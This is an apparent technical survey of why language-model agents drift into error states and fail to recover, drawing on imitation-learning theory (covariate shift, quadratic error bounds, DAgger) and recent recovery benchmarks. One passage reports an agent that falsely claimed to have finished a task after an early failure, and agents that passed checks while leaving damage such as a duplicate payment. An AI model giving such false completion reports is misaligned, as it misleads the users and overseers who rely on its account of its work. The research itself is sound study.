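# Covariate shift and exposure bias as an account of language-model agents' error states

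## Agents, histories and error states

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools. The model reads an instruction and writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This loop continues until the agent declares the task done or runs out of steps. Agents repair software, operate phones and desktop computers, and change customer records. Their actions have lasting effects. For example, a wrong edit stays in the file, and a record of it stays in the text the model reads before each later step.

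Researchers have long studied how trained models behave in situations missing from their training data. In imitation learning, where a model learns by copying an expert's actions, they call this problem covariate shift, meaning that the mix of situations changes while the right response to each one stays the same. A related problem in text generation is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own text. Both ideas are relevant to what an agent does after a mistake. They also matter for measuring that behavior, because researchers who test recovery often plant the mistakes themselves.

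### Policy, history and state

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action. For an agent, that rule is the language model together with its prompt and tools, so changing the prompt changes the policy even if the model stays the same. The agent samples its action from these probabilities, so likelier actions come up more often but none is certain (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore diverge at any step.

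The policy needs something to act on. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, who study agents that operate a desktop through its screen, write the choice of action at step *i* as

$$a_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, o_i, h_{i-1}),$$

where *π* is the policy, *u* the user's instruction, *o* the current screenshot and *h* the record of earlier screenshots and actions. For a coding agent, the printed output of commands takes the place of the screenshots. "History" will mean all of these inputs together: everything the agent conditions on when it acts.

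The state is the history plus the condition of the environment, meaning the files, web pages or databases the agent works on. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) use "state" for the machine alone. The wider sense is more useful here because a mistake can be in either part, and the history may not show everything in the environment. For example, a file the agent has never opened is part of the state but not the history. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested saw only the 20 most recent screenshots, so a screenshot of an error could drop out of the history while the error's effect stayed on the disk.

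A trajectory is one whole run, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Run the agent many times and some states turn up often, others rarely or never. The state distribution records how often. For runs of *T* turns it is

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s),$$

the chance of finding the agent in state *s* at a turn picked at random. The subscript *π* matters more than anything else in the formula. Another policy, set loose on the same files with the same instruction, visits other states. (Long histories almost never repeat word for word, so in practice people compare kinds of states rather than single ones.)

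The running example is a coding agent that has to fix a bug that makes a shop's invoices one cent too high. The fault is in `totals.py`, which adds up the amounts. The agent searches and reads for seven turns, and at turn 8 it edits `display.py`, which only prints them. By turn 20 it has built on that edit by writing a helper function, changing two other files to call it, and adding a test that passes. From the end of turn 8 the agent is in an error state, a state containing a mistake that harms the task and has not yet been undone. Both parts of the state, the code and the history, are worse at turn 20 than at turn 8. There is more code to undo, and the history now includes a dozen turns of reasoning based on the assumption that the fault is in `display.py`.

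In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) work with coding tasks that can take up to 80 turns. They list tracing a bug to the wrong file among the typical mistakes, and in one of their transcripts a model spends its first 29 turns failing to find the bug. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent Kimi-K3 had to place a user's usual salad order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that failure until step 43, when it falsely reported that it had finished. They annotated 619 failed runs of six agents and found a median of 17 steps between the mistake and the first explicit sign of it. Often the sign came only at the last step.

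They define the root-cause step as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task would still have been solvable. In the example, this is turn 8. The takeover depth is the number of steps from the root cause to the start of a test, so an agent that resumes after turn 20 takes over at depth 12.

Deciding whether an action is a mistake takes judgement. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, had software compare agents' actions with reference solutions, and it flagged 1,886 possible mistakes in 4,568 runs. An action that departs from the reference may be a valid alternative, so for doubtful cases they asked whether the action was wrong given the request, the rules and the information available at the time. The edit at turn 8 would not be an error if a programmer could properly fix the invoices in `display.py`.

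### Four ways to the same wrong edit

The wrong edit to `display.py` can come about in several ways, and the file may look identical afterwards in every one of them.

| What happened | Who chose the edit | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked the wrong file | The agent | Own error |
| An experimenter wrote the edit into the transcript | The experimenter | Injected error, in the agent's turn |
| A search tool returned a false result | The agent, misled | Injected error, in the environment |
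| A different model picked the wrong file | The other model | Borrowed error |

An own error is a mistake that the policy under test samples during its own run. Nobody arranges it.

To inject the error in the agent's turn, an experimenter stops the run after turn 7, writes a turn 8 in which the agent decides to edit `display.py`, and lets the real agent continue from turn 9. The agent's history then includes a choice it never made. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) gives a small example of this technique, which it uses to make training data. An agent has looked up a customer named Alice and should now fetch her order. Before that step, the procedure inserts a call to a product tool, which is a legal tool but the wrong one, along with the tool's reply. The right next action is still to fetch the order, because the insertion changes only the text the model reads. When the injected error is a file edit,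 the experimenter must also apply the edit to the repository, or the transcript will describe a change that the agent cannot find.

Injection in the environment corrupts what the agent receives and leaves the agent's own text unchanged. Suppose the search at turn 7 falsely reports that the rounding code is in `display.py`. The edit at turn 8 is then a sensible response to a planted fault. Dokme and colleagues judge an action by the information available at the time, and by that standard the agent has arguably done nothing wrong yet, although the repository is just as broken. *PALADIN* (2025) uses more obvious faults, such as timeouts, malformed replies and errors from the tool's interface. In the main test of *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), software intercepts the first tool call after the model has written it and replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value,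 such as Manchester instead of London. The agent cannot refuse the swap and can only notice afterwards that the reply does not fit its request.

Some collections mix real and injected errors. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) combines real errors from recorded runs with 14 types of injected error, placed either in the agent's plan or in the tool's reply. In its harder cases, a mistake spreads over several rounds or new mistakes are added on top of it.

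The remaining kind is the borrowed error, a natural mistake made by a different model. For example, another model chose `display.py` in its own run, and the agent under test inherits both the repository and the transcript. Lim and colleagues do this with phones. They replay the recorded taps on an emulator until the error has happened, rewrite the history in the new agent's usual format, and let the new agent continue. Nothing in the text marks the earlier steps as another model's, so they look like the agent's own. Lauffer and colleagues make a similar switch from a weaker model to a stronger one when they collect training data, and they do not tell the stronger model about the switch either.

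Researchers often group an agent's own errors with those borrowed from other models as "natural" or "policy-induced", in contrast to injected errors. These labels are accurate in that no one designed the mistakes, but they don't distinguish which model made them. Dokme and colleagues collected errors from ten models and had twelve models resume from them, so most of the runs, as they note, start from another model's history. Hu and colleagues come closer to testing an agent's own errors, because in their main test each agent resumes from its own failures. However, human experts first repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so the agent gets a slightly cleaned version of its history.

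### Off whose policy?

The literature also sorts errors into "on-policy" and "off-policy", and these words depend on a reference policy that authors tend to leave unsaid.

Lauffer and colleagues call ordinary imitation learning off-policy because the training data come from an expert rather than from the student, the model being trained. They worry that once the student errs, it reaches states that the expert's data do not cover. On this view, the agent's own edit at turn 8 is outside the expert's distribution, since a good programmer would rarely or never be in that position.

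In recovery studies, the reference distribution is that of the agent under test. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, contrast "on-policy" errors, which a model made, with synthetic errors, which a program made. In this usage, the agent's own edit at turn 8 is on-policy, while an edit made by the experimenter may be off-distribution. So when the agent picks the wrong file by itself, the error is off the expert's distribution but on the agent's own. These two descriptions are consistent, but a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily think they conflict.

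From here on, each use of "off-policy" specifies whether the reference policy is the expert's or the agent's own. The terms "own", "injected" and "borrowed" refer only to where a mistake came from, not to how unusual it is for the agent. An experimenter may plant a mistake that the agent often makes unaided. These terms also don't always match the labels used in the papers. Wu and colleagues tested recovery in a model trained on solutions with planted errors, but the errors they called "on-policy" came from another model, trained from the same starting point on clean solutions, so they are strictly borrowed errors.

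### Noticing, correcting and completing

Suppose the coding agent resumes after turn 20. It notices the error if it recognises that `display.py` was the wrong place to edit. It corrects the error if it removes that edit and the changes that depend on it, and it completes the task if the invoices come out right. These need not happen in order, and one does not guarantee the next. The agent can remark on the wrong file and carry on regardless, or restore `display.py` and then run out of turns. It can also find the real fault, fix `totals.py` and pass every test without removing the edit to `display.py`.

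Bu and colleagues tested GPT 5.1 alone and in a system where a second model locates things on the screen. Both versions noticed about 34% of the errors, but when they took over directly after the mistake, GPT 5.1 alone completed 23.4% of the tasks and the combined system completed 55.8%. Hu and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the inherited error and 12.2% of runs in which they did not. Recognising the error may have caused this small difference or only been correlated with it.

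Correcting an error does not guarantee that an agent will complete the task. In customer-service tasks, Dokme and colleagues gave models written guidance on how to repair the error. One model, Llama-3.3-70B, corrected ten errors but completed none of the recoveries, because the user's request remained unmet each time. Agents can also pass tests without correcting the error, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on test scores. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

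The recovery rate is the share of error states from which the agent still completes the task. For a policy *π* and a set *E* of *n* error states,

$$R(\pi; E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e \in E} \Pr(\pi \text{ completes the task from } e).$$

Researchers estimate each probability by letting the agent continue from *e* one or more times and counting successes. The estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the set *E*, and it also depends on what counts as success. Lim and colleagues use each task's automatic checker and claim that a run passes only if the agent has repaired the damage and finished the task. The AppWorld result shows that this is not always true, because a checker can pass a run that leaves damage behind. Hu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Dokme and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the agent to correct the error, cause no other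 damage, finish the task and, if there is a user, admit the mistake.

An agent's own errors are hard to collect for *E*, though they seem the obvious choice. They arise by chance, and Lim and colleagues note that each one takes a full run to reach. Different agents also go wrong in different places, which spoils comparisons between them. An injected error is easy to produce, appears where the experimenter wants it, and can be given to every agent. As these difficulties would suggest, only two of the nine earlier recovery benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that Dokme and colleagues compare use only natural errors.

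Suppose an experimenter plants the edit to `display.py` in a hundred transcripts and the coding agent recovers in seventy of them. People who plan to use the agent want to know what it does after it picks the wrong file itself. The question is whether the recovery rate for planted edits helps predict that.

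## Covariate shift and compounding errors in imitation learning

Recovery from planted edits predicts recovery from real ones only if the agent behaves similarly in the two sets of states. Imitation learning has a worked-out theory of a closely related problem, in which a learner trains in the states an expert visits and then must act in states it reaches itself. The central result is that a small error rate can lead to a large loss in performance, and later work has narrowed down when this happens.

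### The definition

A covariate is an input variable. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the correct output. Covariate shift is a change between training and use in which

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x) \quad\text{while}\quad p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x).$$

In imitation learning, *x* is the state and *y* is the expert's action. The learner trains on states from $d_{\pi^*}$, the state distribution of the expert *π\**, and then acts in states from $d_\pi$, the distribution its own policy produces. The expert's rule for choosing an action is the same under both distributions. A good programmer who inherits the wrong edit to `display.py` will revert it, but good programmers rarely make that edit, so recordings of their work hardly ever include the reversal.

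A change in the conditional is a different problem from covariate shift. Suppose the shop decides, after the developers have collected their training data, to round each line of an invoice instead of the total. The same files and bug report now require a different edit, so the old demonstrations are wrong. Under covariate shift, the old demonstrations remain correct, but too few of them cover the states the agent reaches. Developers can therefore fix covariate shift by asking the expert what to do in the new states, or sometimes by giving more weight to old examples that resemble them.

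The distinction is harder to draw when the expert knows something the learner can't see. For example, a colleague may have phoned the programmer and named the faulty file. The recorded history then shows the programmer opening `totals.py` for no visible reason. How often that is the right move, given the visible history, depends on phone calls the agent will never receive. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that such hidden causes do harm even with unlimited data. But they argue that covariate shift caused some driving failures that other researchers had blamed on causal confusion. The learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, they say, and limited data or a model that could not represent the expert made the problem worse.

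### Behavioral cloning

Behavioral cloning is supervised training of a policy $\pi$ on an expert's actions in the states the expert visited, so the loss doesn't measure how the policy acts in other states. For discrete actions, the usual loss on each recorded state-action pair is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is small when the policy gives the expert's action a high probability. Fine-tuning a language model on transcripts of successful agent runs is behavioral cloning with this loss.

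An early case is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, using a camera and a laser range finder. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than having it copy a human driver. The images showed the road from many positions and angles, and each was paired with the correct steering direction. On new simulated images, the network came within two units of the correct direction, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

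Pomerleau hoped to train later versions of his network on a human's driving, but he warned that the network would also need examples of recovering from mistakes. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so a recording of competent driving contains few examples of getting back there. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* presents a version that learned from a human driver in under five minutes, so the warning applied to it.

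Suppose such a network turns slightly late and the vehicle ends up half a metre left of where the driver would have been. The camera now shows a view that is rare in the training data. The network steers less accurately there, so the vehicle moves further left, where the view is rarer still. The learner's own actions cause this covariate shift, whereas in most uses of the term the shift comes from outside, as when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's scans.

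Santana lists many things that can start the drift: a network too small to copy the expert, too few demonstrations, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, delayed controls, and inconsistent experts. Over a long enough run, at least one of these is likely to cause an error.

Drift can get much worse when the learner's previous action is one of its inputs. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car that learns when to brake. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is almost always still braking, so the learner comes to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. Its accuracy on held-out recordings is excellent, but when it brakes by mistake on the road, its own braking becomes the input and it keeps braking. Pomerleau had already guarded against a small version of this problem. One input to his network indicated whether the road had been lighter or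 darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Because this rarely changes between images, he set the input at random early in training to stop the network from simply copying it.

After a coding agent has worked on `display.py` for a dozen turns, its context contains a dozen turns of its own text referring to that file. This repetition could plausibly cause the agent to get stuck, though the driving cases don't prove that it happens.

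Few current agents learn by cloning alone. Developers also use reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs, and the pretraining text includes many examples of people fixing mistakes. The training data for these agents therefore doesn't come from a single expert's states. The theory below is exact only for pure cloning, but it is a guide to how other agents behave in states that their combined training data covers poorly.

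### From an error rate to a quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert it imitates can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let *J*(*π*) be the expected total cost of policy *π*. In the states the expert visits at step *t*, the learner chooses a different action from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon_t$. The error rate *ε* is the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all *T* steps.

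1. Imagine the learner and the expert starting the same task side by side with the same luck, so that whenever both take the same action in the same state, they get the same reply. They stay in identical states until they first disagree.
2. If the first disagreement comes at step *t*, the learner is still in one of the expert's states at that moment. The probability of this is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
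3. After the disagreement, assume the worst: the learner pays 1 at every step from *t* to the end, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 steps, while the expert pays nothing.
4. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps on which that mistake can do harm.

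It matters that *ε* is the error rate on the expert's states, because that is the number developers get when they test a cloned policy on held-out demonstrations. (Spencer and colleagues, in restating the theorem, print the learner's states instead, which makes it a different claim.)

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a task in which the cloned policy's cost is $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. A learner that makes all its mistakes on the first step incurs exactly this cost. With *T* = 50 and *ε* = 0.01, the learner gets step 1 wrong in half of its runs but copies the expert perfectly in all of the expert's later states, so its average error rate is still 1%. If a wrong first step makes all 50 steps cost 1 each, and the expert's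 cost is zero, the learner's expected cost is 25. A low average error rate can therefore accompany a high expected cost, and a coding agent that is weak mainly at choosing the file, early in the run, would be close to this case.

### One mistake that is never undone

Mistakes that are spread evenly over the run do less damage. Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of error at each step as long as it has made no mistake, and that every step after the first mistake is wrong too. This is the coding agent that picks `display.py` and builds on that choice until the run ends. Step *t* is right only if all of the first *t* choices were right, so it is wrong with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of wrong steps is

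$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr] \;=\; T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\bigr)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With *T* = 50 and *ε* = 0.01, this is 50 − 39.1, or about 10.9. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the figure would be *Tε* = 0.5. The first figure is almost 22 times the second, although the learner's skill in the expert's states is the same in both cases.

A puzzle in lecture notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *Imitation Learning*, shows how a learner can follow the right rule and still be wrong. At each step the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and must press one of two buttons, also labelled 0 and 1. The first time, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, a 0 means that the right button is the same as last time, and a 1 means that it is the other one. The learner goes by the button it pressed last. After one slip it applies the rule correctly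 and presses the wrong button every time, until a second slip happens to put it right. It has no example of getting back on track because the expert never slipped. For a sequence task of this kind, Ross and colleagues give an exact formula from earlier work by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes:

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for an error rate of 1%.

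| Steps *T* | Each mistake spoils one step | A second mistake cancels the first | Never undone | Bound *T*²*ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 75.9 | 114.3 | 400 |

When mistakes are never undone, the cost grows close to quadratically only while most runs are still free of mistakes. Going from 10 steps to 50 multiplies it by about 20, but going from 100 to 200 only triples it. Once nearly every run has gone wrong, an extra step can add at most one more wrong step. The bound of 400 for a 200-step task is therefore true but uninformative, since the task can't contain more than 200 wrong steps.

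Some agents come close to the case where mistakes are never undone. Hu and colleagues found long delays between a mistake and its first visible sign, which fits this case. But they annotated only failed runs, so their sample mostly excluded mistakes that the agents quickly fixed.

### The recoverability constant

Many mistakes are cheap to undo. A programmer can restore `display.py` with one command. Ross and colleagues bring this into the theory through a constant *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Let $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and leaving the rest of the task to the expert. Then *u* is a number such that

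$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \;\le\; u$$

for every action and for every state the learner reaches, with *Q* counting only the steps that remain.

The new bound comes from handing the task over one step at a time. Consider runs in which the learner acts for the first *k* steps and the expert finishes. With *k* = 0 the cost is the expert's, and with *k* = *T* it is the learner's. Raising *k* by one gives the learner exactly one more decision, in a state that the learner itself has reached. If it chooses as the expert would, the cost doesn't change, and if it chooses differently, the cost rises by at most *u*. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the learner's average error rate on its own states. Adding up the *T* changes gives

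$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_\pi.$$

With *T* = 50, $\varepsilon_\pi$ = 0.01 and *u* = 2, the extra cost is at most 1, against 25 under the earlier bound.

Much of that improvement comes from the change in the error rate. In the example where mistakes are never undone, the learner errs on 1% of the expert's states and, if every wrong step counts as a disagreement with the expert, on about 22% of its own. Cloning lowers the error rate on the expert's states but guarantees nothing about the rate on the learner's. Lowering that rate requires training on states the learner reaches, which DAgger does by having the expert label them.

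The size of *u* depends on what counts as cost. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, *u* is at most 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself once it takes over. If the cost is harm to the task, Ross and colleagues note that *u* stays constant when the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. In Vodrahalli's reading, the learner then incurs cost only for the turns the expert spends recovering. When the damage is permanent, as when an agent deletes a database that has no backup, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is again quadratic in *T*.

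*u* depends on the task and on how well the expert recovers from a mistake, not on how well the learner does. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, make this explicit by defining recoverability for a task paired with a policy, and they apply it to the expert. (Their version also limits how much better than the expert's choice an action can be.) In the invoice task, a good programmer who takes over after turn 8 restores the file, so the wrong edit adds perhaps one or two turns, whether the coding agent would have recovered in nine runs out of ten or in none. Removing version control from the repository would raise *u*, and replacing the programmer with a weaker one might too. Training the agent to notice its mistakes would not change how many turns the edit adds for the expert.

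The agent's failure to recover enters the bound through $\varepsilon_\pi$. Each further turn spent on `display.py` is another disagreement with the expert and can add as much as *u* again. If *u* is 2, the 13 turns from turn 8 to turn 20 can add as much as 26. A recovery rate instead measures what happens when the agent itself continues from an error state. A low *u* suggests that a skilled successor could recover, but it is not evidence that the agent does.

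The expert's identity also matters because a language-model agent's state includes its history, so an expert who takes over can inherit a dozen turns of mistaken reasoning. A human programmer can ignore those turns, but a language model acting as the expert reads them before every action and may be misled, which would make *u* larger for that expert.

### Three regimes

Practitioners had often found that behavioral cloning worked well despite its quadratic worst case. To explain this, Spencer and colleagues compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state. Let *C* be the largest value of $d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s)$ over all states. If *C* is 3, no state is more than three times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's, so the error rate on the learner's own states is at most 3*ε*. Putting *Cε* into the recoverability bound gives

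$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

For *T* = 50, *ε* = 0.01, *u* = 2 and *C* = 3, the extra cost is at most 3. Once *C* reaches 25, the new term equals the old one, so comparing states no longer tightens the bound.

Spencer and colleagues use this ratio to sort imitation problems by difficulty:

- In the easy regime, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy. With enough data the error rate falls to zero, and plain cloning is the right method.
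- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, so some error always remains, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach at least occasionally. *C* is finite and cloning obeys the bound above.
- In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. *C* is infinite, and only repeated access to the expert can prevent quadratic growth in the worst case.

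ALICE, a family of algorithms proposed for the Goldilocks regime, corrects for covariate shift using stored demonstrations and a simulator. The algorithm runs the learner in the simulator to find which states it reaches, then adjusts the training loss to account for them. Changing the loss also changes the learner and therefore the states it reaches, so the algorithm has to proceed step by step or repeat until the learner and the states settle. In theory, this reduces the extra cost to the order of *Tε* without querying the expert again.

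They also found that the benchmarks then common in imitation learning belonged to the easy regime, where plain cloning gave excellent results. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles problems in which errors compound.

Where a language-model agent belongs depends on how finely one describes its states. The requirement for a simulator is easy to meet, because developers can usually rerun a coding task in a fresh copy of the repository. The obstacle is the ratio *C*. If the expert is a language model that gives every possible action some probability, *C* is finite in principle, but it can still be very large because the state contains the whole history and the ratios for each action multiply. An agent that is twice as likely as the expert to take each of 20 successive actions reaches the resulting history about a million (2²⁰) times as often. With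 a coarser description, such as "the agent has edited the wrong file", *C* may well be modest. That figure is informative only if the expert's response to one state that fits the description is a good guide to the right response in the others.

### Longer tasks and whole demonstrations

The quadratic bound holds *ε* fixed as *T* grows. This is a questionable way to compare short tasks with long ones, because a longer demonstration also contains more training examples. Measuring the data in whole runs instead of steps changes the comparison.

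Suppose the learner chooses from a list of *M* policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state, and that the expert's policy is on the list. The learner sees *n* complete demonstrations and picks any policy that matches all of them. Now take a policy that departs from the expert somewhere in a share *p* of the expert's runs. It matches all *n* demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. The list holds at most *M* such policies, so the probability that any of them survives is at most $Me^{-np}$. Setting this equal to a small number *δ* shows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most a share

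$$p = \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

of runs. The number of steps does not appear. In the remaining runs the learner does exactly what the expert does, so its extra cost is at most *Rp*, where *R* is the highest possible cost of a whole run.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and *δ* = 0.05, *p* is about 1.7%. If the task is scored only as pass or fail, *R* is 1, and the learner fails at most about 1.7 percentage points more often than the expert, whether the task takes 10 steps or 500. If every step can add 1 to the total cost, then *R* = *T*, and the limit on the learner's extra cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching about 0.84 for 50 steps.

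Language models sample their actions, so log loss replaces exact matching as the test of imitation. The sum of $-\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over a run equals the negative log-probability of the whole run, up to an environment term that does not depend on the policy. Minimising this sum fits the distribution of whole runs, and again gives bounds without a separate penalty for length. If the expert also samples its actions, the performance gap between the policy and the expert may shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

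A language-model agent easily meets one condition of this argument, because the same network acts at every step. If each step needed its own rule, *M* would grow exponentially with *T*, and the bound would again depend on length through ln *M*. The other conditions are harder to meet. The expert's policy must be on the list, which is often doubtful. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, ln *M* is also about 78 billion, and the bound is uninformative without more demonstrations than that. The bound is still useful because it shows that length alone does not force quadratic growth.

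This guarantee doesn't depend on recovery either, because it treats every run in which the learner departs from the expert as if it incurred the maximum loss. A policy with a recovery rate of zero could still satisfy it by rarely making mistakes.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

If no policy on the list matches the expert, which researchers call misspecification, more demonstrations cannot bring *p* to zero. Because some chance of error remains at each step, errors have more chances to occur in a longer run, and the total error can again grow with the square of the run's length.

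A language-model agent may be unable to imitate its expert for several reasons. A small model trained on a large model's transcripts may not be able to carry out the same reasoning. An agent that sees only its latest screenshots can't copy an expert who remembers the whole session. Similarly, if a programmer acted on information from a phone call, no amount of training will let an agent reproduce those actions from the visible history alone.

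Training on the learner's own states limits the damage from covariate shift but doesn't remove it. Li and Zhang's bound for such training includes a bias term, the rate at which even the best available policy disagrees with the expert on the worst mixture of states that the learner's policies could produce. This term is zero if the policy class contains the expert's policy. Otherwise, it is multiplied by *T* and the recoverability constant. With a bias of 0.01, a constant of 2 and 50 steps, the bound still includes an extra cost of up to 1, however long training continues. This extra cost grows linearly with *T* rather than quadratically, provided the constant doesn't grow with *T*.

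*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that when a learner can't reproduce an expert's behaviour, more practice on the expert's states helps little, and training should also cover the states that good policies within the learner's reach would visit. The paper's experiments use continuous control tasks, so whether the result carries over to language models is an open question. In the invoice bug example, a strong model might usually read three files and make one perfect edit. A weaker agent that can't do this may still fix the bug by trying an edit, running the tests and reverting what fails, but the strong model's transcripts would contain few of the states it would encounter along the way.

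## DAgger and noise injection as ways to cover error states

A cloned policy does badly in states the expert never visits, so an obvious repair is to add such states to the training data, along with the right action for each. Developers have to choose which error states to collect, because there are too many to add them all. A coding agent, for example, could make thousands of different wrong edits but will only ever make a few of them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the states that the learner reaches when it acts for itself. Noise injection instead collects states that an expert reaches while the expert's actions are disturbed. It usually takes fewer resources and is safer, but developers have to guess what mistakes the learner will make when they design the disturbance.

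### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger in the 2011 paper that contains the recoverability bound. DAgger runs in rounds, and $\hat\pi_i$ denotes the learner at the start of round *i*.

1. A mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ performs the task. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner does.
2. The expert labels every state in the run with the action it would take there, no matter who acted. The labels don't change the run.
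3. The labelled states join those from all earlier rounds.
4. Developers train a new policy on the whole collection, and it becomes the learner for the next round.

Developers usually set $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round ordinary behavioral cloning. After the last round, they keep the policy that did best in validation runs.

Suppose the coding agent makes its wrong edit at turn 8 of such a run and builds on it until turn 20. A programmer then labels each turn in the record with what the agent should have done. At turn 8, it should have opened `totals.py`. At turns 9 to 20, it should have undone its work in `display.py`, which it never did. This one bad run therefore yields twelve examples of undoing a mistake, each with a little more to undo than the last.

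The mixing coefficient $\beta_i$ controls how far the runs can go into error states. If it is 0.5, the programmer chooses about half of the actions, and the agent has a 1 in 4,096 chance of acting alone from turn 9 through turn 20. Mixing is useful in early rounds, when the learner makes mistakes that later versions won't repeat. But the finished agent will act without help, so the average of $\beta_i$ over the rounds has to shrink towards zero. Ross and colleagues bound how much the expert's help changes the distribution of states, but the bound is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below 1/*T*, or 2% for a task of 50 steps.

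### What the guarantee covers

The analysis treats DAgger as a case of online learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes a decision and then learns what it cost. Here the decision is a policy, and the cost is its disagreement with the expert in the states from that round's runs:

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Regret is how much worse the sequence of policies did than the best single policy, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds *N* grows:

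$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \varepsilon_N \le \gamma_N \to 0, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

Retraining on all the data so far has this property for suitable losses. If we ignore the mixing, each $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is a policy's error in the states it reaches itself. The best of the *N* policies can't be worse than their average, so at least one of them has an error of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$ in its own states, which is the error rate in the bound *uTε*.

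The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola as the policy's parameters change. Penalised linear regression meets this condition, but neural networks generally don't, so for a language model the theorem motivates DAgger without guaranteeing its performance. In practice, DAgger has often worked well with neural networks. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to *T*, even with unlimited runs per round. And $\varepsilon_N$ has to be small, which means a single policy must be able to match the expert across all the states the learner visited.

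### Karts and Mario

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. A linear controller learned to predict a person's joystick steering from game images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavioral cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps are nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method that adds a new policy to a random mixture in each round, the kart still fell about twice per lap after the last round. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and stopped falling after 15. If a lap counts as one task of about 1,000 steps, the theory would suggest that far more rounds are needed.

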